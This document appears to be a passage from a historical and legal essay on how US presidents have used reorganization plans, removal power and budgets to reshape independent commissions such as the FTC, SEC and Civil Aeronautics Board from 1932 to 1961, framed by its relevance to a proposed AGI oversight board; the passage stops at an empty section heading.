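# Presidential reorganization authority and the independence of US commissions, from the Brownlow Committee to proposed AGI boards

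## What makes a US commission independent, and how a president can change one

An independent commission is a multi-member US federal body that Congress has placed outside the president's ordinary chain of command. Examples include the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Most federal agencies sit inside departments, such as Commerce or Justice, whose heads the president can dismiss at any time. Presidents have sought similar control over the commissions since at least 1937, when the Brownlow Committee, a panel Franklin Roosevelt had set up, proposed moving them into the departments. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court gave presidents much of that control by allowing them to fire FTC commissioners at will.

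The contest over commissions is partly about firing people and, less visibly, about which body holds which legal power. Congress creates agencies by statute, and the statute assigns each power or duty, called a function, to a named body or officer. Functions can be moved from one body to another. Notes to the U.S. Code's *Federal Trade Commission established; membership; vacancies; seal*, the section that sets up the FTC, record two such moves. When Congress created the commission in 1914, it abolished the Bureau of Corporations, an office in the Commerce Department, and transferred the bureau's staff and functions to the FTC. In 1972 Congress transferred administration of the Flammable Fabrics Act from the FTC to the new Consumer Product Safety Commission. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, calls Congress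 the "primary architect" of these agencies. Congress can abolish them, rearrange them or split their powers among other agencies.

### The FTC as a typical commission

The president nominates the FTC's five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to the same party. Each serves for seven years, but Congress gave the first five members terms of three, four, five, six and seven years so that the seats would never all expire together. Anyone who fills a vacancy serves only the rest of the predecessor's term, so the terms stay staggered. Between two and four seats expire during a four-year presidency. A new president inherits earlier presidents' commissioners and may have to wait for terms to expire or members to resign before getting a majority.

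Removal protection limits a president who wants to fill a seat sooner. It is a statutory rule that lets the president dismiss a member only for stated causes. For the FTC, the causes are "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", which do not include disagreement over policy. The Supreme Court held the FTC clause invalid in 2026.

Other commissions look broadly similar. Bednar (2018) compared 24 of them in *Statutory Characteristics and Current Configurations of Independent Commissions*. The most common size was five members, and the average term was six years. Staggered terms applied at 17 commissions and a party limit at 19. Only 16 of the 24 statutes included removal protection, and only 11 combined it with a party limit.

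The SEC's statute limited how many commissioners could belong to one party but did not protect them from removal. Courts, including the Supreme Court, had for years written as though it did, and Bednar found no case in which a judge had to decide the point. So part of the SEC's insulation, the legal features that keep a president from dictating a commission's decisions, rested on an assumption.

A quorum is the number of members who must take part before a body can act. The FTC's statute does not set one, so the commission wrote its own rule. For decades that rule required a majority of the members, and in *FTC v. Flotill Products* (1967) the U.S. Supreme Court held that two votes were enough to approve an order when three commissioners had taken part. The FTC's *Quorums* (2005) reduced the requirement to a majority of the members who are in office and not recused from the matter. Two commissioners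 can now run the agency if the other three seats are empty, and the wording of the rule would also allow one commissioner to run it if the other four were empty.

If a statute fixes a commission's quorum, a president can eventually stop the commission from acting by nominating nobody, and the Senate can do the same by confirming nobody. The National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, is one of several bodies that Bednar found had lacked a quorum a number of times since 2000. The FTC's own quorum rule protects it from this, but also means that a president who empties the opposition party's seats still has a working agency.

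As for what the commissioners do with their votes, the FTC (2025) describes its powers in a memo on its enforcement authority:

- It can investigate, with subpoenas for documents and witnesses.
- If it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, it can issue a complaint and try the case in-house. An administrative law judge, a hearing officer inside the agency, holds something like a trial. Either side can appeal to the full commission, and a company that loses there can go to a federal appeals court.
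- It can go directly to a federal court for an injunction against a breach of any law it enforces. In competition cases it has used this power mainly to hold up mergers.
- It can write rules that define unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that knowingly breaks one is liable for civil penalties.

Few bodies combine the powers to investigate, prosecute, judge and legislate, so a president would understandably want a say in how this one uses them.

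### Humphrey's Executor

Congress gave FTC commissioners protection from removal in 1914, but the Supreme Court did not settle whether that protection was constitutional until *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

President Hoover nominated William Humphrey, a sitting commissioner, for another seven-year term in 1931. Humphrey had described his own agency to the press as a "bureaucracy gone insane", a remark the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in its 2026 opinion. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, asked for Humphrey's resignation that July. He made no complaint about Humphrey's conduct and wrote only that the administration could pursue its aims best with people of his own choosing. In August he wrote more frankly that he did not feel that "your mind and my mind go along together" on the commission's policies. Humphrey refused to resign, and on October 7 Roosevelt removed him in a single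 sentence that gave no cause.

Humphrey continued to insist that he was still a commissioner and that the government owed him his salary of $10,000 a year, until he died in February 1934. His executor sued for the four months of unpaid salary. The Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the government, asked the Supreme Court whether the statute let the president remove a commissioner only for the listed causes and, if so, whether the Constitution allowed that restriction.

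On the statute, the government had a decent precedent in *Shurtleff v. United States*, where the Court had let a president fire a customs appraiser for reasons other than those listed in the appraiser's statute, which contained the same list of causes. Justice Sutherland, writing for a unanimous Court, answered that the appraiser had no fixed term, so treating the listed causes as the only grounds for removal would have given him a job for life, whereas FTC commissioners had seven-year terms. Sutherland also pointed to the debates of 1914, in which members of Congress had described a body free of executive control except in the choice of its members.

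The constitutional question was harder because only nine years earlier, in *Myers v. United States*, the Court had ruled that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, and had used sweeping language about the president's power over executive officers. Sutherland confined *Myers* to "purely executive officers" such as postmasters, who carry out the president's work. On his account, the FTC acted partly like a legislature when it filled in the details of a broad standard such as "unfair methods of competition", and partly like a court when it heard cases. It also reported to Congress and advised judges on remedies. He called these activities "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial".

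Sutherland reasoned that if Congress may create a body to do such work, it may also require that body to act independently of the president. It may therefore protect the members' jobs, because a person who serves at someone else's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence" against that person. Sutherland also worried about how far the government's position would extend. The Solicitor General, arguing for the president, had conceded that it would equally expose members of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads, and judges of the Court of Claims to removal by the president.

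Whether Congress could protect an officer from removal therefore depended on the character of the office, and for nine decades this test supported removal protection at one commission after another. Its weak point was always the premise that the FTC exercised no executive power, which the Court rejected in 2026 when it overruled what was left of the decision.

Even at full strength, though, *Humphrey's Executor* protected less than people tend to assume. The suit was for back pay, and Humphrey had died fifteen months before the ruling. The case concerned an officer's dismissal, and the ruling did not guarantee that an officer who stayed in the job would keep any duties.

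### Replacing members, directing decisions, moving functions

A president who wants different results from a commission can go after its members, its decisions or its functions.

A president can change a commission by replacing its members, as Roosevelt tried to do at the FTC. This can happen slowly, as terms expire and the president fills the seats, or quickly, through dismissal where the law permits. Most of the FTC's protections limit such replacement. Staggered terms slow it down, a party limit caps how many members can come from one party, and the Senate can refuse a nominee. Removal protection was meant to prevent quick dismissals.

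A president can direct a commission's decisions without replacing its members, either by telling them what to do or by requiring them to clear their plans with the White House first, as President Trump did with commissions' draft rules in 2025. The formal obstacle is that the statute gives the decision to the commission. The practical obstacle is again removal protection, because a president has little means of enforcing an instruction to a commissioner he cannot fire.

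Moving a commission's functions leaves its members in place but takes decisions away from them. The FTC went through a mild version of this in 1950. Until then, the commissioners as a group hired and supervised the staff, divided up the work, controlled the spending and chose their own chairman. President Truman's Reorganization Plan No. 8, which the U.S. Code still prints, gave the chairman control of staffing, the division of work and spending, and let the president choose the chairman. The commissioners were as hard to fire as before and still had a vote on every case, but the staff who prepared those cases now worked for a chairman the president had picked.

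Under Truman's plan, the chairman still had to follow the commission's general policies and get its approval for the heads of major units, and the full commission kept the power to decide cases and make rules. The same technique could go further. At its furthest, it becomes absorption, which moves a commission, or all its functions, into a department whose head answers to the president. Under a 1939 law, a president could also propose abolishing an agency on the ground that earlier transfers had left it with no functions.

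Moving a commission's functions elsewhere can defeat removal protection without dismissing anyone, because the protection keeps a person in an office but does not fix what the office controls. Humphrey's executor had a case because Roosevelt had fired Humphrey and stopped his pay. A commissioner whose functions have been transferred to a cabinet secretary keeps the title and salary, and so has no dismissal to challenge in court.

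### Statutes, reorganization plans and executive orders

A president needs more legal authority to move a function than to dismiss a commissioner. How much a president can move depends on which of three legal instruments is available.

A statute can change a commission in nearly any way the Constitution allows, including abolishing it. The bill needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. A Senate minority can usually block it by refusing to end debate.

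A reorganization plan is a document in which a president proposes structural changes under a special procedure. Congress grants the power to do this, called reorganization authority, for a limited time. Once in effect, a plan changes the law on who holds a function, just as a statute would. For example, under the 1914 Act, the FTC chose its own chairman. A plan that neither house had voted to adopt gave that choice to the president, and the corresponding sentence of the U.S. Code now reflects the change.

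That was possible because, under most versions of the authority, a plan took effect unless one or both houses voted to reject it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025) explains. A plan's opponents therefore had to assemble a majority. Presidents submitted more than 100 plans between 1932 and 1984, and most took effect. The limits on a plan's contents varied with the law in force. The 1932 act barred a president from abolishing an agency. The 1933 act allowed the abolition of agencies and their functions, but not of a whole department. The 1939 act left out the power to abolish functions, and the 1945 act restored it. From 1977, plans could not abolish enforcement functions or programs set up by statute. The last version expired in 1984, and no president has had the authority since.

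An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal officials. The president can use one to direct how officials use their existing powers or to rearrange offices that the president controls. An order alone cannot take away a function that a statute has given to a particular body. The one apparent exception is the 1932 act, which let President Hoover reorganize agencies by executive order, subject to cancellation by either house of Congress within 60 days. The legal force of those orders came from the act. Without such a law, an order moving the FTC's rulemaking power to the Commerce Department would not change who legally holds that power, even if it put pressure on the people involved.

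### Why the question arises for an AGI board

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. An AGI board is a proposed multi-member body with power over the development or use of AGI.

An AGI board would be useful mainly because it could refuse people, possibly including the president or people who work for the president. Anyone drafting its statute would probably start from the FTC's features. Removal protection is now doubtful for any board that enforces federal law against private companies, because the Congressional Research Service interprets the 2026 ruling as likely applying to all such commissions. Even a board whose members were protected from removal would need to keep its functions. If a president could transfer the power to halt an AGI project from the board to a cabinet secretary, the board could no longer use that power, even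 if its members served their full terms.

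## 1932 to 1940: the Brownlow Committee's proposal and the refusal of Congress

Before the 1930s, presidents had moved a commission's functions only in wartime. In *Government Organization* (1937), a Senate committee report, Byrnes recounted how President Wilson used a 1918 act to shift the FTC's work on the coal business to a wartime Fuel Administration. The change lapsed soon after the war. In 1922, President Harding's advisers drew up a plan to move the independent agencies into departments, except those that performed quasi-judicial work. Congress did not act on the plan.

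The 1932 act was the first general grant of reorganization authority. It let President Hoover regroup agencies by executive order but not abolish them. The Congressional Research Service notes that one of the act's stated aims was to keep regulatory agencies separate from executive ones. Either house could cancel an order without the president's signature, a power known as a legislative veto. In December 1932, a month after losing the election, Hoover sent Congress orders regrouping 58 agencies. The House cancelled them all, arguing that the job belonged to the incoming president. Hoover's attorney general, William Mitchell, concluded that the veto was unconstitutional because one house could not legislate alone, a view the Supreme Court adopted in 1983.

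Congress rewrote the act on March 3, 1933, the day before Franklin Roosevelt took office. The new version allowed abolition and dropped the legislative veto. An order took effect after 60 days unless Congress passed an ordinary law against it. The president could veto that law, so opponents in practice needed two-thirds of both houses.

Roosevelt issued 27 orders before this authority expired in 1935. One of them abolished the U.S. Shipping Board, which had regulated ocean shipping, and transferred all its functions to the Commerce Department. Roosevelt had the same authority when he fired William Humphrey from the FTC in the autumn of 1933, but he left the agency in place.

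### The charge against the commissions

In March 1936 Roosevelt appointed three specialists in public administration, Louis Brownlow, Charles Merriam and Luther Gulick, to study how the executive branch was organized. The President's Committee on Administrative Management (1937), usually called the Brownlow Committee, reported the following January. It counted more than a hundred agencies that supposedly reported to the president, compared this arrangement to the sheds and silos of an old farm, and proposed putting all administrative work under twelve departments.

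The committee called the dozen or so independent commissions a "headless 'fourth branch'" of government. It said that Congress had no effective way to supervise them, the president could not control them, and the courts could rule only on whether their actions were legal.

The committee argued that a commission makes policy, which in a democracy should be the responsibility of someone voters can punish. A commission also decides cases about particular companies, and those decisions should be free from political influence. Because the same people do both jobs, independence leaves the policy work unaccountable, but presidential control would corrupt the decisions in individual cases.

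The committee argued that the commissions were not even good independent judges. People with an interest in policy properly lobbied the commissioners, but the commissioners then had to rule on those people's cases. The commissioners also acted as prosecutors, so their rulings could look like excuses for accusations they had already made.

The committee acknowledged that the commissions had been "honest and competent" but thought this beside the point, since they had been so only by choice. It also worried about their growing number. Congress kept creating new commissions to deal with new problems, and the committee expected forty to fifty of them within a decade.

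### Dividing a commission in two

The committee proposed to move each commission into a department and split it into an administrative section and a judicial section. The administrative section would work for the department's secretary, and through the secretary for the president. Its chief would have career tenure and its staff would be civil servants. The judicial section would depend on the department only for "housekeeping" such as budgets and supplies. The president would appoint its members, with Senate approval, to long, staggered terms, and could remove them only for causes listed in the statute.

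Robert Cushman, a political scientist at Cornell University, wrote the supporting study of the commissions, which the committee published with its report. He traced the difficulty to the same mixture of policymaking and judging and favored separating the two within a department.

In 1937, if the FTC suspected a soap company of false advertising, its staff investigated, the commissioners voted on whether to issue a complaint, an examiner they employed took the evidence, and they decided whether to order the company to stop. Under the plan, the department would have taken over the investigation, the complaint and the preliminary hearing, and prepared the record. The commissioners, as the judicial section, would have ruled on that record.

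The department would also have made rules. It would presumably have requested court injunctions as well, because the administrative section was to "initiate action", though the FTC mostly acquired the power to seek them later. In fields with many routine cases, the department would even have made the first decision, leaving the judicial section to hear appeals on questions of law.

The commissioners would therefore have kept their terms, their removal protection and their final vote, but lost the power to start proceedings. If a secretary did not want a case against the soap company, the administrative section could drop it before it reached them. The commissioners could still stop the government from punishing a company unfairly, but they could not make it act against one.

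The line between the sections would not have been fixed either. The committee recommended its plan partly because presidents could work out the details "experimentally by Executive order", and because moving a function between sections would cause less of a fight than moving it out of a commission. This flexibility is an advantage for a manager but a serious weakness for someone relying on the judicial section's independence, since the president would have helped decide which questions counted as judicial.

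### Responsibility or political control

In support of the plan, the President's Committee on Administrative Management argued mainly that voters blamed the president for how the government performed, yet he had to "detour around powerful administrative agencies" that took no direction. A related complaint was that nobody could coordinate policy if separate commissions dealt with railroads, banks and radio.

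Critics feared that regulation would follow the president's politics. The committee answered that departments already regulated business without scandal. The Secretary of Agriculture policed meatpackers and stockyards, and departments administered more than twenty similar laws. Political officials in those departments also judged the cases, so the committee argued that an independent judicial section would be an improvement.

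The committee also pointed out that commissioners already spent most of their time deciding cases on files their staff had prepared, so the plan would only make an existing division of labor official. This was its weakest reply, because those staff worked for the commissioners, and under the plan they would work for a cabinet secretary. The committee conceded that the commissions had divided the work but not the responsibility for it.

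In August 1937, a rival report appeared, written by the Brookings Institution, a research organization, for a Senate committee under Harry Byrd, a Virginia Democrat. Dearborn (2018) compares the two reports in *The Foundations of the Modern Presidency*. Brookings denied that the commissions' policy work belonged to the president. It argued that commissions "do what Congress would if it had the time" when they write rules and resemble courts when they hear cases, and it recommended leaving them alone. The Supreme Court had reasoned in much the same way in *Humphrey's Executor* two years earlier.

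The Brownlow Committee answered that argument too, saying that Congress did not in fact supervise the work it had delegated. Keeping a commission independent of the president therefore did not put it under congressional control, and often left it unsupervised. Brookings better explained where the commissions' powers came from, but this objection was hard to answer.

At hearings in 1937, members of Congress asked whether a commission would stay independent inside a department, and Brownlow could not assure them that it would. The plan provided for independence only in final decisions, but a regulator also exercises power when it chooses which rules to write and which companies to pursue.

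### The defeat of 1938

The proposal for the commissions never reached a floor vote. Senator James Byrnes of South Carolina managed the reorganization bill for the administration, and the version he reported in August 1937 already exempted nine regulatory bodies. Byrnes said these and the other exempt agencies were so closely allied to Congress that Congress should keep the right to reorganize them.

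The bill still contained several contentious provisions. It would have let the president reorganize other agencies by executive order for three years. It would have abolished the General Accounting Office, which checked federal spending for Congress, and given most of its controls to the president's Bureau of the Budget. It would also have created a Department of Welfare and replaced the three-member Civil Service Commission with a single administrator.

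In March 1938 Senator Burton Wheeler, a Montana Democrat, proposed that no reorganization take effect until both houses had approved it. The amendment failed, 39 to 43, and the Senate passed the bill, 49 to 42. The House then amended the bill, 151 to 113, to let Congress cancel a reorganization by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. Roosevelt accepted the change days after declaring that such a resolution would be unconstitutional. But in April the House voted 204 to 196 to send the bill back to committee, which killed it.

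The court-packing fight contributed to opposition to the reorganization bill. In February 1937, weeks after the Brownlow report, Roosevelt had asked Congress for power to appoint up to six additional Supreme Court justices. That plan had collapsed by the summer, but Wheeler, who led the Senate opposition to it, was now attacking the reorganization bill, and opponents could easily describe a second request for power as part of a pattern. Roosevelt published a letter denying that he wished to be a dictator, which gave them the word to use against him. Representative Hamilton Fish, a New York Republican, predicted government "by the President, and for the President".

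No one can say how many votes the bill lost because of the court fight. Dearborn mentions the fight only briefly, alongside a recession, the advance of dictators in Europe, objections to the new department and the dispute over the audit. The margin was eight votes, so any one of these could have been decisive.

### The 1939 Act and its 21 exemptions

The administration returned in 1939 with a smaller bill that left the audit unchanged and created no departments. Two amendments nearly changed its character. On March 21 the Senate adopted Wheeler's amendment requiring Congress to approve each reorganization plan. Voteview's *76th Congress > Senate > Vote 8* (1939), a page in a roll-call database, gives the count as 46 to 43, while Dearborn has 45 to 44. The next day the Senate reconsidered the amendment and rejected it, 44 to 46. The House rejected an amendment that would have let either house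 of Congress cancel a plan, 193 to 209. The final bill passed the House 246 to 153 and the Senate 63 to 23, and Roosevelt signed it on April 3.

Under the Reorganization Act of 1939, the president sent Congress a numbered reorganization plan, which took effect after 60 days unless both houses passed a concurrent resolution against it. A fast-track procedure guaranteed opponents a vote. If a committee had not reported a resolution after ten days, a member who favored the resolution could move to take it from the committee, and each house could debate it for no more than ten hours. Plans could transfer or combine functions, or abolish agencies left with no functions. The president had to submit any plan before January 21, 1941.

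Congress exempted 21 agencies from reorganization. No plan could transfer, consolidate or abolish any of them, in whole or in part, or "all or any of the functions" they held. The exemption protected the agencies' powers, whereas removal protection only limits the President's ability to fire their officials.

In *Agencies Proposed to be Exempted under Reorganization Act of 1939*, Dreibelbis and Hooff (1941) traced how the list of exempt agencies took shape. They worked for the Federal Reserve, which had an interest in the list because the Senate had added the Fed to it late.

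| When the agency entered the list | Exempt agencies |
|---|---|
| In the original House bill (15) | FTC; SEC; Interstate Commerce Commission; Federal Communications Commission; National Labor Relations Board; Federal Power Commission; Tariff Commission; Maritime Commission; Board of Tax Appeals; Employees' Compensation Commission; Civil Service Commission; General Accounting Office; Veterans' Administration; Coast Guard; Army Engineer Corps |
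| Added in the House (3) | National Mediation Board; National Railroad Adjustment Board; Railroad Retirement Board |
| Added in the Senate (3) | Federal Reserve's Board of Governors; Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation; Mississippi River Commission |

The original bill had also exempted the National Bituminous Coal Commission, which regulated the soft-coal industry. A Pennsylvania Democrat moved to strike the exemption, and the House agreed. Roosevelt's second plan of 1939 abolished the commission and gave its functions to the Secretary of the Interior. Members tried and failed to exempt the Forest Service, the Rural Electrification Administration, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board and the Civil Aeronautics Authority, among others.

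The act also added "any independent regulatory commission or board" to the bodies covered by the Budget and Accounting Act of 1921. Byrnes had said that a similar clause in the 1937 bill would remove doubt that the Bureau of the Budget controlled the commissions' budgets. Roosevelt's first plan of 1939 moved that bureau from the Treasury to his new Executive Office. Although the president could not take a function from the FTC, his own staff now reviewed its budget requests.

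### Did Congress reject a unitary executive?

In Dearborn's interpretation, Congress rejected the unitary executive theory when it refused to give the president control of the commissions and the audit. Under that theory, the Constitution gives the president all executive power and therefore control over everyone who exercises it. On his account, Congress granted reorganization authority because it accepted a different idea, that a president elected by the whole country can reorganize agencies better than legislators tied to their districts.

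Part of this argument is persuasive. The Brownlow Committee rested its case against the commissions on the constitutional claim, Brookings attacked that claim, and Congress kept the commissions out of every version of the bill from August 1937 on. Members who exempted the FTC while letting Roosevelt reorganize dozens of other bodies plainly thought the FTC was different.

But the votes are poor evidence of a decision about constitutional theory. The bill before the House in April 1938 exempted the commissions, so the House could not have been rejecting presidential control of them. The Senate had sided with Roosevelt on the audit when it defeated, 47 to 36, an amendment to protect the official who ran the General Accounting Office.

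The 1939 list does not follow a constitutional line either. It included the Coast Guard, the Army's engineers and the Veterans' Administration, which had supporters in Congress but were not independent commissions. The coal commission regulated an industry, yet it lost its place on the list. If Congress had been acting on principle, it would probably have exempted regulatory commissions as a class. Instead it bargained over them by name, and it also gave the Bureau of the Budget a role in the commissions' finances. Congress clearly refused to let the president move certain commissions, but that is narrower than rejecting the theory.

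### The Civil Aeronautics Authority

Civil aviation became the test of how much a place on the list protected an agency. Congress had created the Civil Aeronautics Authority in 1938, with five members to regulate airlines, a separate administrator and an Air Safety Board to investigate accidents. *Transport*, a Time magazine report from that year, credits Senator Pat McCarran of Nevada with securing removal protection for the five members, though not for the administrator, as a last safeguard against White House control.

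McCarran also tried to protect the Authority's functions, but on March 22, 1939, the Senate rejected his amendment to add the Authority to the exempt list by a vote of 38 to 41 (Voteview 1939).

Roosevelt reorganized it a year later in two steps. The White House's *Reorganization Plan No. III* (1940), sent to Congress on April 2, moved aircraft registration, pilot training and much of the everyday work of safety regulation from the five members to the administrator. The members kept the power to set safety standards and to suspend or revoke certificates after a hearing. Nine days later, the White House's *Reorganization Plan No. IV* (1940) placed the whole organization in the Commerce Department and the administrator under the commerce secretary. Without dismissing any of the five members, Roosevelt had transferred some of their functions to an official who lacked their protection against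 removal.

Plan IV also transferred the Air Safety Board's functions to the five members, now renamed the Civil Aeronautics Board, and abolished the offices of the safety board's members.

The Civil Aeronautics Board had more independence than a commission would have had under the Brownlow scheme. It was to make rules, decide cases and investigate "independently of the Secretary of Commerce", whereas Brownlow would have put rulemaking and investigations under the secretary. Roosevelt (1940), in *Statement on the Civil Aeronautics Authority Under the New Reorganization Plans*, relied on this independence when critics formed what they called a "lobby to save lives". He argued that the three existing bodies quarreled and that none had a voice in the cabinet. The old safety board could investigate a crash but could not change a rule to prevent the next one, and the new board could do both.

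Roosevelt also promised that the board would control its own staff and submit its own budget, but the plan's text put the board's budgeting and personnel functions under the secretary's "direction and supervision". The Congressional Record (1940) shows that Representative Ben Jensen, an Iowa Republican, made this point in the House on May 7. He said the board could appoint its own people only subject to the secretary, and that the way to keep it independent was to keep it out of the department. He was right about the wording, but its effect would depend on whether a secretary used the power to deny the board staff or only to process its payroll.

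The House voted against Plan IV the next day, 232 to 153. That vote would have blocked the plan under the one-house veto of 1932, but the 1939 Act required both houses to disapprove, and the Senate declined to do so on May 14, 34 to 46. The plan took effect on June 30, 1940, and its aviation provisions remained law until Congress repealed them in 1958.

The Authority was not on the list of exempt agencies. An exemption would have barred both plans, regardless of the Senate's view of them in 1940. McCarran's amendment would have passed in March 1939 if two senators had changed sides.

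## 1945 to 1977: reorganization plans that reached the commissions

The 1939 exemptions expired in January 1941, along with the reorganization authority they limited. After the United States entered the war, Congress let the president rearrange agencies until six months after the war ended (Moe, 2001, *The President's Reorganization Authority*). Much of the work of the Maritime Commission, one of the 21 agencies exempted in 1939, went to a War Shipping Administration under a single head.

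In 1945 President Truman asked for permanent authority to submit reorganization plans. Congress instead passed the Reorganization Act of 1945, which expired in the spring of 1948 and kept the rule that a plan took effect unless both houses voted against it. The act shielded only 11 agencies, including the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) and the SEC.

For the other commissions, Congress substituted a narrower protection. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Pre-1960s Attempts to Create a U.S. Department of Transportation* quotes the clause, which covered any "quasi-judicial or quasi-legislative function possessed by an independent agency". A plan could not further limit the agency's independent judgment in writing rules or deciding cases. A president could therefore move such a commission into a department, but could not make its rules or rulings subject to the secretary's approval. The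 Brownlow Committee's 1937 proposal would have protected only the rulings and given rulemaking to the department.

### The 1949 Act

In January 1949 Truman asked again, this time for a law that exempted no agency. The House passed a bill on February 7, the day it was introduced, by 358 to 9. The bill exempted the Federal Reserve, the SEC, the ICC, the railroad labor and retirement boards and the whole military establishment. Charles Halleck, an Indiana Republican, tried to add every other independent regulatory commission to the exemptions, but the House refused.

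The military exemption caused the most trouble, because it also protected the Army engineers' dams and river works. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, former president Herbert Hoover complained to Truman that the engineers' contractors were bombarding senators with telegrams. Senator John McClellan, an Arkansas Democrat who managed the Senate bill, said the hearings had convinced his committee that exempting any agency would lead to many more exemptions. His bill exempted no agency but let either house veto a plan by itself. The Senate's version prevailed, and Truman signed it on June 20, 1949.

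The 1949 Act ended the commissions' exemptions but made reorganization plans easier to veto, because one house could now do so alone. Under this rule, the House's 1940 vote against the civil aviation plan would have been enough to stop it. But each time a president sent a plan affecting a commission, its supporters now had to win a majority in one house within 60 days to block it. An exemption, once enacted, had protected a commission without further votes.

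### The Hoover Commission and the chairmen

Hoover had a stake in the 1949 Act because he was leading the Commission on Organization of the Executive Branch, usually called the Hoover Commission, which Congress had created in 1947 to study the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service notes that some Republicans hoped the commission would help them dismantle parts of the New Deal. After Truman won the 1948 election, the commission leaned toward improving management instead.

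Hoover's commission was content to keep the independent commissions, which Brownlow's committee had wanted to break up, as long as each had a chairman with real administrative power. Durham (1949), in *An Appraisal of the Hoover Commission Approach To Administrative Reorganization*, found this understandable because the commissions spent relatively little. The nine regulatory commissions employed about 12,000 people and cost $57 million a year, while the executive agencies spent more than $40 billion.

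A task force run by the Brookings Institution, which had defended the commissions in 1937, wanted to merge the regulators of railroads, airlines and shipping into one body. Truman did not propose that merger, but he followed the advice about chairmen and sent Congress plans for seven commissions on March 13, 1950.

Truman's message, published by the Truman Library (1950), quoted the Hoover Commission's view that managing employees distracted commissioners from regulating and that they sometimes managed them badly. The smallest of the seven commissions had more than 600 employees and the largest more than 2,000. Each plan gave the chairman the same control of staff, work and spending as the FTC plan did. The full commission could still revise the budget request and decide how much each major program received. Four of the plans also let the president choose the chairman, a power he already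 had at the other three.

Truman insisted that the plans would not affect the commissions' independence in regulating. But a chairman picked by the president would supervise the staff who prepared the cases, as at the FTC.

### Kennedy's attempt to speed up the cases

By 1960 the main complaint about the commissions was delay. James Landis, a former SEC chairman, surveyed them for President-elect Kennedy. His *Report on Regulatory Agencies to the President-Elect* (1960) found that the average formal case the Civil Aeronautics Board closed that year was 32 months old. The Federal Power Commission had calculated that even with three times its staff it would not catch up on its natural gas cases until 2043.

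Landis thought the volume of business was the main cause, but he also blamed budgets. Under the 1939 Act, the president's Bureau of the Budget reviewed the commissions' spending requests, and Landis described the bureau as stingy from about 1952. Between the fiscal years 1950 and 1955, the number of new securities offerings filed with the SEC rose from 496 to 849, while the staff the bureau approved fell from 1,130 to 717. The wait before an offering could go ahead, 20 days under the statute, grew to between 40 and 60 days. Landis did not blame the White House alone, since the agencies had trimmed their own requests and Congress had cut them further. But a president could have weakened the SEC considerably through its budget without submitting a reorganization plan.

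In his *Special Message to the Congress on the Regulatory Agencies* of April 1961, Kennedy praised Truman's plans and asked for more. He wanted each chairman to answer to the president for managing the agency and to hold the chair only as long as the president wished, while keeping a separate seat as a member. He also wanted commissions to pass most cases to small panels or staff, with the full commission choosing which decisions to review, much as the Supreme Court chooses its cases. He added that neither presidents nor Congress should intervene, except openly as a party, in cases that the law required an agency to decide on recorded evidence.

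The plans he sent that spring mainly concerned delegation. Under the FTC plan, as Justia reproduces it, a decision by a panel, a single commissioner, a hearing examiner or an employee would count as the commission's own. The chairman would assign the people who did this work, including the other commissioners. A chairman chosen by the president could therefore influence who decided a case, although the full commission could still review the decision.

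The table sets the two rounds side by side. Official notes from the U.S. Government Publishing Office (1961) give most of the 1961 outcomes.

| Commission | Truman's proposal, 1950 | Outcome | Kennedy's proposal, 1961 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate Commerce Commission | Chairman runs staff and spending; president picks chairman | Senate vetoed it, May 17 | None | None |
| Federal Trade Commission | Same | Accepted | Panels and staff may decide cases | Accepted; House declined to veto, 178–221 |
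| Federal Power Commission | Same | Accepted | None | None |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Same | Accepted | Panels and staff may decide cases | Senate vetoed it, June 21 |
| Federal Communications Commission | Chairman runs staff and spending | Senate vetoed it, May 17, 50–23 | Panels and staff may decide cases | House vetoed it, June 15 |
| National Labor Relations Board | Chairman runs staff and spending; general counsel's office abolished | Senate vetoed it, May 11 | Panels and staff may decide cases | House vetoed it, July 20 |
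| Civil Aeronautics Board | Chairman runs staff and spending | Accepted | Panels and staff may decide cases | Accepted; Senate declined to veto, 33–38 |

### Why some plans survived

In 1950, Congress let the president choose the chairmen of the FTC, the Federal Power Commission and the SEC. It vetoed the plan for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), where the president already chose the chairman, by a wide margin (Voteview, *81st Congress > Senate > Vote 333*, 1950). These results do not fit the explanation that Congress objected to presidents choosing the chairmen.

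The labor board's plan was different in substance. In 1947 the Taft-Hartley Act, passed over Truman's veto, had taken much of the board's power to start cases and given it to an independent general counsel. Truman's plan would have abolished that office and returned its powers to the board. In a telegram published by the Truman Library, he called the existing arrangement a "two-headed freak" and denied that the plan reopened the fight over Taft-Hartley. His denial is hard to accept, because who may bring a case against an employer or a union matters about as much as who decides it, and Congress had settled who could bring cases only three years before.

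The 1961 plans make a better comparison, because they proposed much the same change for each commission. The House vetoed the FCC plan on June 15 and refused to veto the FTC plan on June 20, as Voteview's *87th Congress > House > Vote 45* (1961) shows. *House ready to ram Kennedy's FCC plan*, a report in the trade magazine Broadcasting, named Speaker Sam Rayburn and the House subcommittee on regulatory agencies among the FCC plan's opponents, although both Rayburn and the subcommittee's chairman were Democrats like Kennedy.

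Congress vetoed the plans for the FCC and the labor board in both rounds, but never those for the FTC and the Civil Aeronautics Board. This suggests that the outcome depended more on the agency, or at least on the people who cared about it, than on the proposal. Unions and employers both watched the labor board closely. Politicians may have cared about who licensed the radio and television stations in their districts, though the votes cannot prove this.

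The SEC is the best evidence that a plan's content also affected whether Congress accepted it. Congress let Truman strengthen the commission's chairman in 1950, but in 1961 the Senate rejected Kennedy's plan to let panels and staff decide SEC cases. Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine, a Democrat, opposed the plan but acknowledged in the Congressional Record that Congress shared Kennedy's concern about how the commissions were working. A senator who wanted faster decisions but disliked this way of getting them could only accept or reject the plan, not amend it.

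### The abolition of the Maritime Commission

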